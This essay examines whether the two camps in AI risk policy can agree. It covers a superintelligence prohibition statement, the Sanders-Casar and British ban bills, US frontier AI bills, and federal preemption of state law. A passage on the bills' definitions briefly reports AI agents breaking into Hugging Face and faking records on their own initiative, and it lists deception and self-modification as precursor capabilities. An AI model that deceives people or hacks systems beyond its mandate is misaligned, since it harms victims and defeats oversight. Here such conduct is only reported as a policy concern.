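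Respondents chose among several options for superhuman AI, from never developing it to developing it as quickly as possible. The often-quoted 64% and 5% both come from that question, while the 73% comes from a separate one about approaches to AI development:

- 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or only once people have confirmed that it is safe and controllable.
- 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation.
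- 5% wanted developers to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

The 64% includes the 30% who answered "never" and so want something stricter than the statement. The other 34% or so chose an answer that matches the statement's safety condition but doesn't include public buy-in.

The 73% support for regulation is better evidence of support for the moderates' position, since regulation allows development to continue. Respondents rated each approach separately, and 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both policies. They may have wanted more caution without choosing between a pause and regulation.

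Tegmark turned the 5% into a slogan, "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But 16% of respondents were content with development under current conditions, 5% as fast as possible and about 11% through normal business processes. The 95% described as not wanting a race therefore includes that 11% and everyone who was undecided.

Some respondents may also have struggled with the questions. When asked about possible reasons not to develop superhuman AI, 66% called human extinction a good reason and 23% called it a bad one. A few of the 23% may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others were probably confused by the negative wording.

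Results in other polls vary greatly with the wording. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which only 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. Far more people, 66%, called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, but people can think so without expecting extinction. In the 2026 poll cited by Ted Lieu's office, 86% of voters wanted companies to be able to shut their systems down. Americans seem to agree more about having a way to shut AI down than about prohibiting superintelligence, though different pollsters asked the two questions nine months apart.

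### Why people with different views of alignment signed

Nate Soares would have written a different statement, according to Mowshowitz, but he signed this one to avoid "the narcissism of small differences". A prohibition that applies only to superintelligence is a partial victory for someone who wants an international halt.

Bengio signed the statement but still hopes to reach superintelligence. He wrote that to "safely advance toward superintelligence", scientists must work out how to design AI that is fundamentally incapable of harming people, and the public needs a stronger say. Russell's reasoning was closer to ordinary product safety. He considers it reasonable to require precautions first because the developers themselves think their technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

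Daniel Kokotajlo called the statement "basically common sense" and acknowledged that it wasn't a detailed policy proposal. He recalled hearing people at OpenAI say that they needed to sell the public on AGI, or the public would be angry and not let them build it. His recollection gives some support to the second condition, which would require companies to win the public's consent.

Other signatories don't seem to want superintelligence under any circumstances. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary". If scientists announced that they had solved alignment, Bengio might want to proceed, while Moore presumably would not. They can both sign the same sentence because neither condition is close to being met.

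Some people signed only after their hopes for a less drastic approach had faded. Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* describes a couple who fund alignment research. They had held off on supporting earlier calls for a pause because they hoped that AI companies would make more progress on alignment and that society would prepare. They changed their minds when AI capabilities advanced much faster than either.

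Not everyone who shares the statement's concerns signs it. Some researchers who favour a ban have declined to support similar statements because they disliked an ambiguous word, wanted a clear way to lift the ban, or preferred to save their political influence for a crisis. Others, such as Winter and Bullock, object to banning frontier development by treaty.

### Dean Ball's objection

Ball's main complaint is that nobody could carry out the statement without doing something its signatories would dislike. His argument in the debate with Tegmark has four steps:

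1. A ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and any workable definition would also cover useful systems, such as the one that solves mathematics.
2. In practice, officials would therefore ban whichever future model seemed too frightening. He suggested that they might allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7.
3. Scientists can't find out whether superintelligence is safe by theory alone. They have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a constrained setting.
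4. With a ban in force, only a specially approved group could do that research. It would have a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel", which could itself be dangerous.

Ball also doubted that countries would cooperate. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had called for never building superintelligence. The condition about proving safety bothered him more, because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. Kokotajlo replied that the condition was probably meant as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

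Ball is much less worried than most moderates. Asked for his p(doom), he answered 0.01%, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously. But his objection doesn't depend on that number. The podcast's host, who signed the statement and puts the risk at 1% or more, agreed that the statement would be hard to turn into effective policy and that a ban by one country alone would carry real competitive risks.

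### The replies

Scott Alexander defended vague statements of values. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander argued that such a statement lets people see how many others share their concern, and that they can then work on specific plans. He disputed Ball's assumptions about what those plans would look like, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing.

Tegmark pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". In the debate, he also argued that a law needn't define superintelligence at all. American regulators require manufacturers to measure a drug's benefits and side effects, and independent experts decide whether to approve it. There is no special rule against medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs, as thalidomide did. A law could similarly require an AI company to show that it could keep a powerful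 system under control.

Tegmark's answer to Ball's first step is good, but as Ball noticed, it changes the proposal from a ban on superintelligence to a licensing system for frontier AI. Such a system could block a model well short of superintelligence if its developer couldn't rule out that it would help with biological weapons. Ball added that aviation regulators set standards for an aircraft's parts, such as the alloy in a turbine blade, and for how the manufacturer manages risk, rather than asking for proof that the aircraft will never crash. Nobody yet has comparable standards for keeping a superintelligence under control.

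The analogy with medicine is weakest on Ball's third step. A drug company can test a new medicine on a few hundred volunteers, and a bad result harms only some of them, whereas a failed test of a superintelligence could harm everyone if the pessimists are right. Moderates can reply that developers would test a series of gradually more capable systems, but a regulator would still have to decide how far the series could go, and the statement gives no guidance on that.

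Mowshowitz rejected the idea that the only options are building superintelligence as soon as possible or accepting a global organisation with unchecked power. He doesn't think anyone can prove that a superintelligence is safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Another participant, Simeon, observed that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power.

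The strength of Ball's fourth step depends on how complete the prohibition has to be. Several national regulators could license AI separately, much as they license medicines, without any of them having a monopoly. But one permissive country could then let a company build what the others had forbidden. Preventing this would take something closer to MIRI's draft agreement, under which the American and Chinese governments would jointly decide what everyone may train. A plan from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, is meant to avoid this dilemma. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. That would reduce the danger of a monopoly, but inspectors would have more developers to watch.

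Ball has since joined OpenAI, and he is listed as a signatory to *Pacing the Frontier* in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made on the day of publication. He evidently supports building the tools for a slowdown, though he objects to a prohibition that doesn't specify how anyone would use them.

### Whether this is agreement on a policy

The signatories agree that developers should have to convince scientists and the public before building superintelligence, rather than critics having to prove that it is dangerous. A government that accepted this burden of proof could not let a company build superintelligence while scientists were still divided over whether it was safe.

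But a common-ground measure must be a policy both camps prefer to no action, and the statement is compatible with policies one camp would reject. In the earlier worked example, the moderate gained from preparing for a halt but lost from halting immediately. A government could present either policy as carrying out the statement, so the answer to Alexander's question about doing nothing depends on which policy is meant.

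This disagreement would matter soon. If a legislator asked the signatories whether Anthropic should stop its automated research, they would probably give several answers, because they never had to agree on when development of superintelligence begins. Stix and Maas advise tying abstract agreements to something concrete. The signatories could, for example, name the scientific bodies that would judge safety and say which uses of AI in AI research must wait for those bodies' approval.

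Alexander may be right that shared values come first and plans follow, but campaigners against child labour had decades to settle the details, and Jurkovic forecasts superintelligence in early 2028. The Sanders-Casar bill is an early attempt to supply some of the details missing from the statement.

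## How support changes when a prohibition becomes a bill

People could sign the 2025 statement without agreeing on what superintelligence is, who would enforce a ban or how long it would last. Legislators who wrote bans in September 2026 had to settle all three questions. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released its text on 23 September. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. Neither bill is likely to become law soon, but both lost the support of some people who share their sponsors' worries.

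### An American ban and an immediate pause

The definition of superintelligence became narrower between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar's 3 September announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the bill's text, a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks to qualify, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

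The bill's ban would be permanent, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, Associated Press, 2026). The 2025 statement would let development resume once scientists and the public were satisfied. Under the bill, even if researchers solved alignment, Congress would have to change the law before anyone could build a superintelligence.

The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, the threshold the EU uses for its strictest duties. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*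 (2026).

The length of the pause would therefore depend heavily on the president, who would nominate the department's leaders. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules, while one who wanted a long halt could leave some posts empty. Donald Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", would presumably fill them quickly. A long pause would also restrain developers less over time as algorithms improved. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could stay just under 10²⁵ FLOP and match a model that would take 9 × 10²⁵ today.

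Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign for officials to watch for. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A ban would be far stricter than monitoring, because existing models already have some of these characteristics.

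People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to the ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies that broke them would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being dissolved. The new department would also have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

### A British ban that starts with precursors

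The campaign group ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The definition doesn't refer to how intelligent the system is.

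Much of the draft concerns earlier stages of development. The Home Secretary would have to list four "precursor skills", each exercised without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies. The main suppliers of computing power would keep a register of their customers and, as far as they knew, what each customer used it for. Automated AI research would be illegal.

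Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and the court would normally have to order the model's destruction.

The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity if a precursor skill in one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level, even if the company had broken no law. The order would lapse within six months unless the Home Secretary renewed it and told Parliament why. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such expiry date.

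Moderates could support much of the draft. It would protect whistleblowers, let companies report accidents without fear of prosecution, and require emergency plans that the government would have to rehearse every six months. The criminal offences are harder to accept. Suppose a security company in London trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that they can fix the weaknesses. Because the company is deliberately improving the model's hacking skill, the draft would count this as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. Prosecutors might never bring such a case, but the staff would be relying on their restraint.

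The ban on automated research would also affect people trying to make AI safer. An engineer could let a model run experiments if a person had approved its goals and methods before each important stage. But a laboratory couldn't let a model choose its own experiments overnight, even if the aim was to align its successor. Researchers could still use each generation of AI to align the next, as Benjamin Todd hopes, but only more slowly and under close supervision.

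### What the definitions would catch today

The best current models could meet one of the American bill's two definitions but not the other. METR reported in November 2026 that these models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. That performance, together with their ability in mathematics, might meet the September summary's requirement that they "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks.

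It would be harder to show that models beat people in most domains. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, and most of the errors involved visual perception. The sponsors' summary also doesn't specify whether to compare a model with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field, which could change the answer.

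The precursor characteristics would cover far more systems. Almost any chatbot can deceive people if a user tells it to write a fraudulent email, and OpenAI's agents faked records on their own initiative during the attack on Hugging Face. A department ban on every system that can deceive people would cover most of the models now on sale.

Whether a model counts as a superintelligence under the British definition depends on how a court would interpret "circumvent". OpenAI's Astra has reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, according to Fortune. A model that could cripple hospitals while evading the police might count under a broad reading, but probably not if the court required it to be able to overpower the state. The precursor test is much easier to meet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed the hacking skill the draft describes.

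The table compares the definitions of superintelligence but leaves out the precursor clauses. Its second row covers the system Dean Ball imagined in his debate with Max Tegmark.

| System | American summary, 3 September | American bill, 23 September | British draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best current models | Arguably covered | Probably not covered | Covered only on a broad reading |
| AI that outdoes everyone at mathematics, coding and legal reasoning | Covered | Depends on how officials count domains | Covered if its coding ability makes it a dangerous hacker |
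| AI that can disable Britain's defences but do nothing else | Covered only if it could disempower humanity | Covered only if it could disempower humanity | Covered |

Ball predicted that any workable definition would also cover useful systems. The precursor clauses are the best evidence for his view, since they would restrict defensive hacking tools and ordinary chatbots long before anyone built a superintelligence. But legislators could fix much of this problem by regulating what companies do with such systems rather than banning a capability.

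### Three American proposals without a ban

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI without prohibiting superintelligence. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

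The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of these three bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is close to the licensing system Tegmark described when he compared AI with medicines. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

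| Proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | Power over releases | Power over development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Training with 10²⁵ FLOP, precursor characteristics or superintelligence | New Department of AI | Approval needed | Immediate pause, then charters |
| British bill | Better precursor skills, automated research or a threat to national security | Home Secretary and criminal courts | Emergency orders of up to six months, renewable | Criminal offences |
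| FRONTIER Act | A model the regulator finds dangerous | Regulator in Commerce | Can block a model | No binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Plans to release an advanced model | Regulator in Commerce | Approval needed | Approval comes at the release stage |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Findings of evaluators, including those inside companies | Regulator in Commerce | Can block a model | Can require limits on growth in capabilities |

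The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what both camps could want. Moderates could use its limits on capability growth to get the slower acceleration Todd wants, and pessimists could press for a limit of zero. Its timing is a problem because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, whereas the Sanders-Casar pause would start at once. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, after Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence.

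Some members of Congress preferred a much lighter approach. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

### What people asked for in September

Roll Call described "industry and government calls for a pause" that month, but most of the prominent requests were for something weaker. Amodei called for pacing the frontier and Wiener for a slowdown, while Anthropic and OpenAI pledged only to slow down. Cappelletti reported that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were at odds with Trump over calls for more government oversight, which isn't the same as asking the government to stop their work.

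Technology executives also urged the United Nations to act, according to the headline of *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). This appeal fits what some of them had said earlier in the year. Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

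Sanders wanted companies to act on older promises that didn't depend on what their rivals did. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reports that in August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, citing their statements that they would stop or pause if their systems became too risky to control. Anthropic, for example, had said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling" of models that outpaced its safeguards. But each company would judge for itself whether it had reached that point. Casar objected that letting companies follow their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

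### Why some people held back

The employees who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill didn't all sound like pessimists. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", which a moderate could also say. Scholz also called the ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is a weaker claim than saying it should be permanent.

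The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, didn't endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with "taking superintelligence seriously" but said "a more measured approach is necessary". He didn't dispute the danger, and three weeks earlier he had called for Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end reckless competition, so his reservation seems to be about the method.

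In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). More than 100 lawmakers had backed ControlAI's general campaign by December 2025 (California Insider, *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*). The drop is only weak evidence that the bill's details put lawmakers off, because the earlier figure included members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and some supporters may not have signed the letter.

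Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the UK government said a ban wasn't the right approach but was exploring narrower action on national security risks. A bill like Sobel's very rarely becomes law without government support.

The clearest objection to the American bill was that it mandated a domestic pause without an international agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed this. Beliefs about alignment affect how people weigh this objection, because someone who thinks the danger is greater can accept a less effective pause.

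Suppose the American pause lasts two years and would prevent one catastrophe in five if China joined, but only one in 20 if the United States paused alone. By the arithmetic Matthew Barnett used, a pause of that length has to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 1.4 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today.

| Estimate of the risk without a pause | Reduction if China joins | Reduction if the United States pauses alone |
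| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| 80% | 16 points | 4 points |

The moderate would support only the joint pause, while the pessimist would also support pausing alone. The fractions are invented. A pessimist who expected a less careful Chinese company to take the lead might also think pausing alone would increase the risk. But the example shows how two people can make the same complaint about a bill and vote differently.

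Beliefs about alignment affect support for a permanent ban more directly. Bengio, who still hopes to reach superintelligence safely, would have reason to want a way to lift it. Sobel's case for his bill is closer to MIRI's. In an article for PoliticsHome, he wrote that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "nobody will control it once it exists". Someone who agrees has little reason to object to the penalties, but they look excessive to someone who thinks careful developers will probably succeed.

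Distrust of government played a smaller part in public comments on these bills, although Trump told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. That distrust may matter more if one of the bills comes close to passing. The Sanders-Casar bill would let a department under the president's control decide which companies may build advanced AI. After the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, a company could reasonably fear losing its charter for political reasons.

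### National bans or international agreement first

Many who disagreed about the American bill still wanted an agreement with China. AI safety was expected to be central to Trump and Xi's talks in Washington that week. Sanders urged them to ban superintelligence, while Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted "basic inspections and safety standards". Khanna's proposal would be easier for moderates to accept, and Sanders's ban would also require inspections.

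In Britain the two sides disagree about whether domestic law or international agreement should come first. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international one and would oblige the government to seek a treaty. On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law.

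The compact's list is close to the measures both camps already support, and it doesn't include a ban. ControlAI can answer that a country asking others to give up superintelligence is more convincing if it has done so itself. But the draft's offences apply only to work carried out in the United Kingdom, so a company could avoid them by moving its research to California. Parliament could instead pass the duty to seek a treaty, the register of computing power and the emergency plans now, and bring the criminal offences into force once other countries adopt similar ones. That would answer the objection to acting alone, though pessimists would worry about other countries taking too long.

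## Whether modest measures help or hinder stronger ones

Pessimists hope the modest laws both camps support will lead to stricter ones and eventually to a halt, while moderates may hope the same laws will make a halt unnecessary. They can't both be right, and some people who want a halt think campaigning for modest laws makes it less likely.

### What a modest law can lead to

Few pessimists expect a modest law to prevent extinction by itself. Mandatory testing might catch a dangerous flaw, but pessimists mostly value such laws for exposing dangers and preparing the way for stricter rules. A legislator who has voted for one AI law may also find it easier to vote for a second.

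Regulators need practice too. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that only the federal government could carry out the complex regulation that dangerous AI might require, and that it can't acquire the expertise in days or even months. He supports creating the legal framework even if officials run it badly at first, because it would be ready if new evidence alarmed them.

But a weak enough law may teach regulators very little. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework with cursory descriptions of its safety practices, and California can't realistically demand more. Illinois requires audits, but the AI companies choose and pay the auditors, who will compete to be the most lenient unless somebody sets standards for them.

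### Lost time and complacency

Advocates who campaign for a weak law have less time to campaign for a strong one. This matters most to people who expect superintelligence soon. If Jurkovic's median date of early 2028 is right, a campaign that began today and took a year would use up most of the time left.

Endorsing a bill takes much less work than campaigning for it. When legislators were considering SB 53 and the RAISE Act, no stronger bill was competing with either, so groups that wanted a global ban could publish a statement of support and go back to their main work, and many did. Most people can understand why an organisation that wants a halt would also ask for annual reports, though a few might wonder about it. By late 2026, however, Congress had several stronger proposals before it, and endorsing the mildest could help party leaders justify choosing it.

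A modest law could also make legislators less willing to pass a stronger one, if they feel they have already dealt with the problem. The earlier worked example gives a sense of how large this effect would have to be to matter. In that example, an immediate halt was worth 520 units to the pessimist and −110 to the moderate. Suppose the chance of such a halt is 10%, and that a disclosure law is worth 5 units to the pessimist and 1 to the moderate unless a halt makes it redundant.

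| Effect of the law on the chance of a halt | Pessimist's net gain | Moderate's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls from 10% to 9% | −0.7 | +2.0 |
| Stays at 10% | +4.5 | +0.9 |
| Rises from 10% to 11% | +9.7 | −0.2 |

A shift of one percentage point in either direction is enough to turn one of them against the law. The moderate has less to fear if any halt would come only after a reliable warning, because the moderate in that example gained from such a halt.

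Complacency is a much weaker objection to more substantial measures. Preparing for a halt was worth 182 units to the pessimist. An immediate halt was worth 520 but had only a 10% chance of happening, so ruling it out would lose 52 units, and the pessimist would still want to prepare. On these invented numbers, pessimists should worry about complacency when a law does very little, but hardly at all when it builds something they would need later.

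### Whether moderate proposals make a halt sound extreme

In October 2023, Leahy and Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of privately thinking AGI development should stop while publicly promoting "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They said this led politicians to hear that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling, and that only a minority wanted to stop. The group that had proposed these policies called them a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe complained that this description made a moratorium look extreme, as doing nothing was, and that AI companies used it against them.

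They called this lying, but several commenters disagreed. One replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another asked whether most of the people accused really believed that development should stop, since requiring everyone to say so could turn ordinary disagreement into an accusation of dishonesty.

The minimum-wage reply answers the charge of lying but not the practical complaint, because politicians can still get the wrong impression if a hundred people mention only the $15. Both sides could accept a campaigner who asks for the modest law and adds that it isn't nearly enough. Connor Leahy did roughly that in 2026, when he praised the AI Kill Switch Act and said more work was needed on extinction risk.

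Nate Soares made a related complaint about SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalled advising its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to write stronger rules. They wrote a milder bill, which legislators weakened further. After the veto, one of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares thought the mildness was the problem. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance discussed AI regulation as if AI were any other young industry, and he thought their reaction made sense, because people who expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports. He admitted that he and the drafter had each found support for what they already believed.

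Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which suggests the drafter was right about what could pass. Few people, if any, seem to have opposed SB 1047 because it was too weak. But Soares was more concerned with what politicians learn about the danger from a bill, and Newsom's signature on a milder bill doesn't show what they learned.

### Experiments on small requests

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the question since the 1960s. In the foot-in-the-door effect, people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. For *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those whom the researchers had previously asked to display a small sign on the same subject.

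Later studies gave weaker support for the effect. Beaman and colleagues' (1983) meta-analysis, *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, found mixed evidence, with some results in the opposite direction. Burger (1999) reviewed the research again in *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure* and concluded that several psychological processes operate at once, some making people more likely to agree and others less.

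Unlike householders deciding on a sign, legislators deciding on a bill face lobbyists, donors and elections, and the people who vote on the second bill may not be the ones who voted on the first. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) offers a closer comparison. It found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure, enrolling households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the mild measure would achieve. If AI policy works the same way, pessimists can reduce the risk of complacency by saying plainly how little a disclosure law does.

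### A label on medicine and a label on cigarettes

American drug regulation began with a modest law. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labels and made manufacturers disclose certain dangerous ingredients, such as morphine, but it didn't require them to test medicines before selling them. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. Federal inspectors could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and in 1962, after thalidomide, it required evidence that they worked.

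With cigarettes, by contrast, modest laws helped block a stronger measure. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, Congress required a warning on each packet and stopped states from requiring any other. It later banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. In 1996, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to claim authority over cigarettes themselves. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 2000, partly because Congress had spent decades passing narrower tobacco laws, beginning with the one on labels. The FDA did not get clear authority until 2009.

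The drug history fits the hope that modest rules give officials experience and a place to start, but disasters came before both of the stronger laws, and Congress might have passed them without the 1906 act. In the tobacco case, the modest laws blocked a stronger rule under the Court's reasoning, but a powerful industry had good reason to keep regulation weak whatever Congress did in 1965. In both cases, a change in public attitudes could have produced both the weak law and the later one, or a lack of concern could have prevented the later one, and we can't observe what would have happened without the weak law.

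The short history of AI legislation also includes examples on both sides. Bullock notes that a federal draft bill of June 2026 took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53 and added audits and a regulator. But in Colorado, which passed a demanding law in 2024 on AI used in decisions such as hiring, Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) as saying the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

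### The price of overriding state AI laws

The dispute matters in Congress, where lawmakers have repeatedly proposed to override state AI laws. Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law when the two conflict or when Congress says so. A weak federal AI law could therefore block stronger state laws, as the federal cigarette labeling law did.

| Proposal | What states would give up | What they would get in return |
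| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 moratorium | Enforcing any law aimed specifically at AI, for ten years | No federal AI rules |
| June 2026 draft | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Federal disclosure rules, incident reports, licensed auditors and $100 million a year for a federal AI centre |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, permanently | Similar duties, plus emergency orders against dangerous models |
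| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision | Only laws weaker than the federal one | A national minimum |

The moratorium, described in R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, was the easiest to reject. The Senate defeated it on 1 July 2025 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). The vote was 99–1, and the moratorium's opponents included state attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). By November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill (Center for American Progress, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption*).

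Moderates disagree about how much to concede. Bullock would exchange state laws on catastrophic risk for stronger federal rules on the same subjects, and thinks most of the AI safety community would support or tolerate this. But he judged the June draft harmful on balance because courts would probably read it as blocking much more, including laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so by blocking them Congress might lock in the rules of 2026 just as AI became more dangerous.

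Leicht proposes a broader trade in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, in which Congress could also override some state laws on other AI issues in return for narrow but strong rules on frontier models. Writing a version of SB 53 into federal law wouldn't be enough, because people worried about frontier safety already have SB 53. They would need at least fairly light testing before release, or rules that apply to a whole company rather than to single models. Leicht wanted a quick deal because he expected voters to care more about jobs and children than about frontier risk, which would lead allies in a broad coalition to drop the frontier clauses whenever that helped a bill pass.

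So far, those who refused the early offers have received better ones. The break-ins of summer 2026 also made frontier safety far more prominent than Leicht had expected. But none of the offers has become law, so waiting has produced no federal protection.

The July bill would have left a gap in oversight. ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the override would never expire and would start immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. Someone who trusted federal regulators to catch up might accept a short gap, but would still want the override to wait until the auditors were ready.

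Pessimists would lose little direct protection if SB 53 disappeared, since they don't expect it to prevent extinction. They might accept losing it in exchange for a real government power to stop development, and the July bill came surprisingly close to providing one. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Final orders would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, doesn't clearly cover internal use.

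But the July bill would also have had auditors assess whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and a pessimist wouldn't want a company to justify a chance of extinction with faster drug discovery. A pessimist would also want states to remain able to pass stricter laws. The July clause might have spared California's proposed "speed limits", because they don't concern transparency, audits or incident reports. The June draft would probably have blocked them, because they regulate development directly.

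Trahan's November revision should satisfy most people in both camps, because states could still go further than Congress. But it leaves unclear how to tell whether a state law is stronger. Suppose the federal law required independent audits but gave companies 15 days to report an incident. New York requires a report within 72 hours but no audit. A judge who compared the laws clause by clause would keep New York's deadline, while one who compared them as a whole might strike it down.

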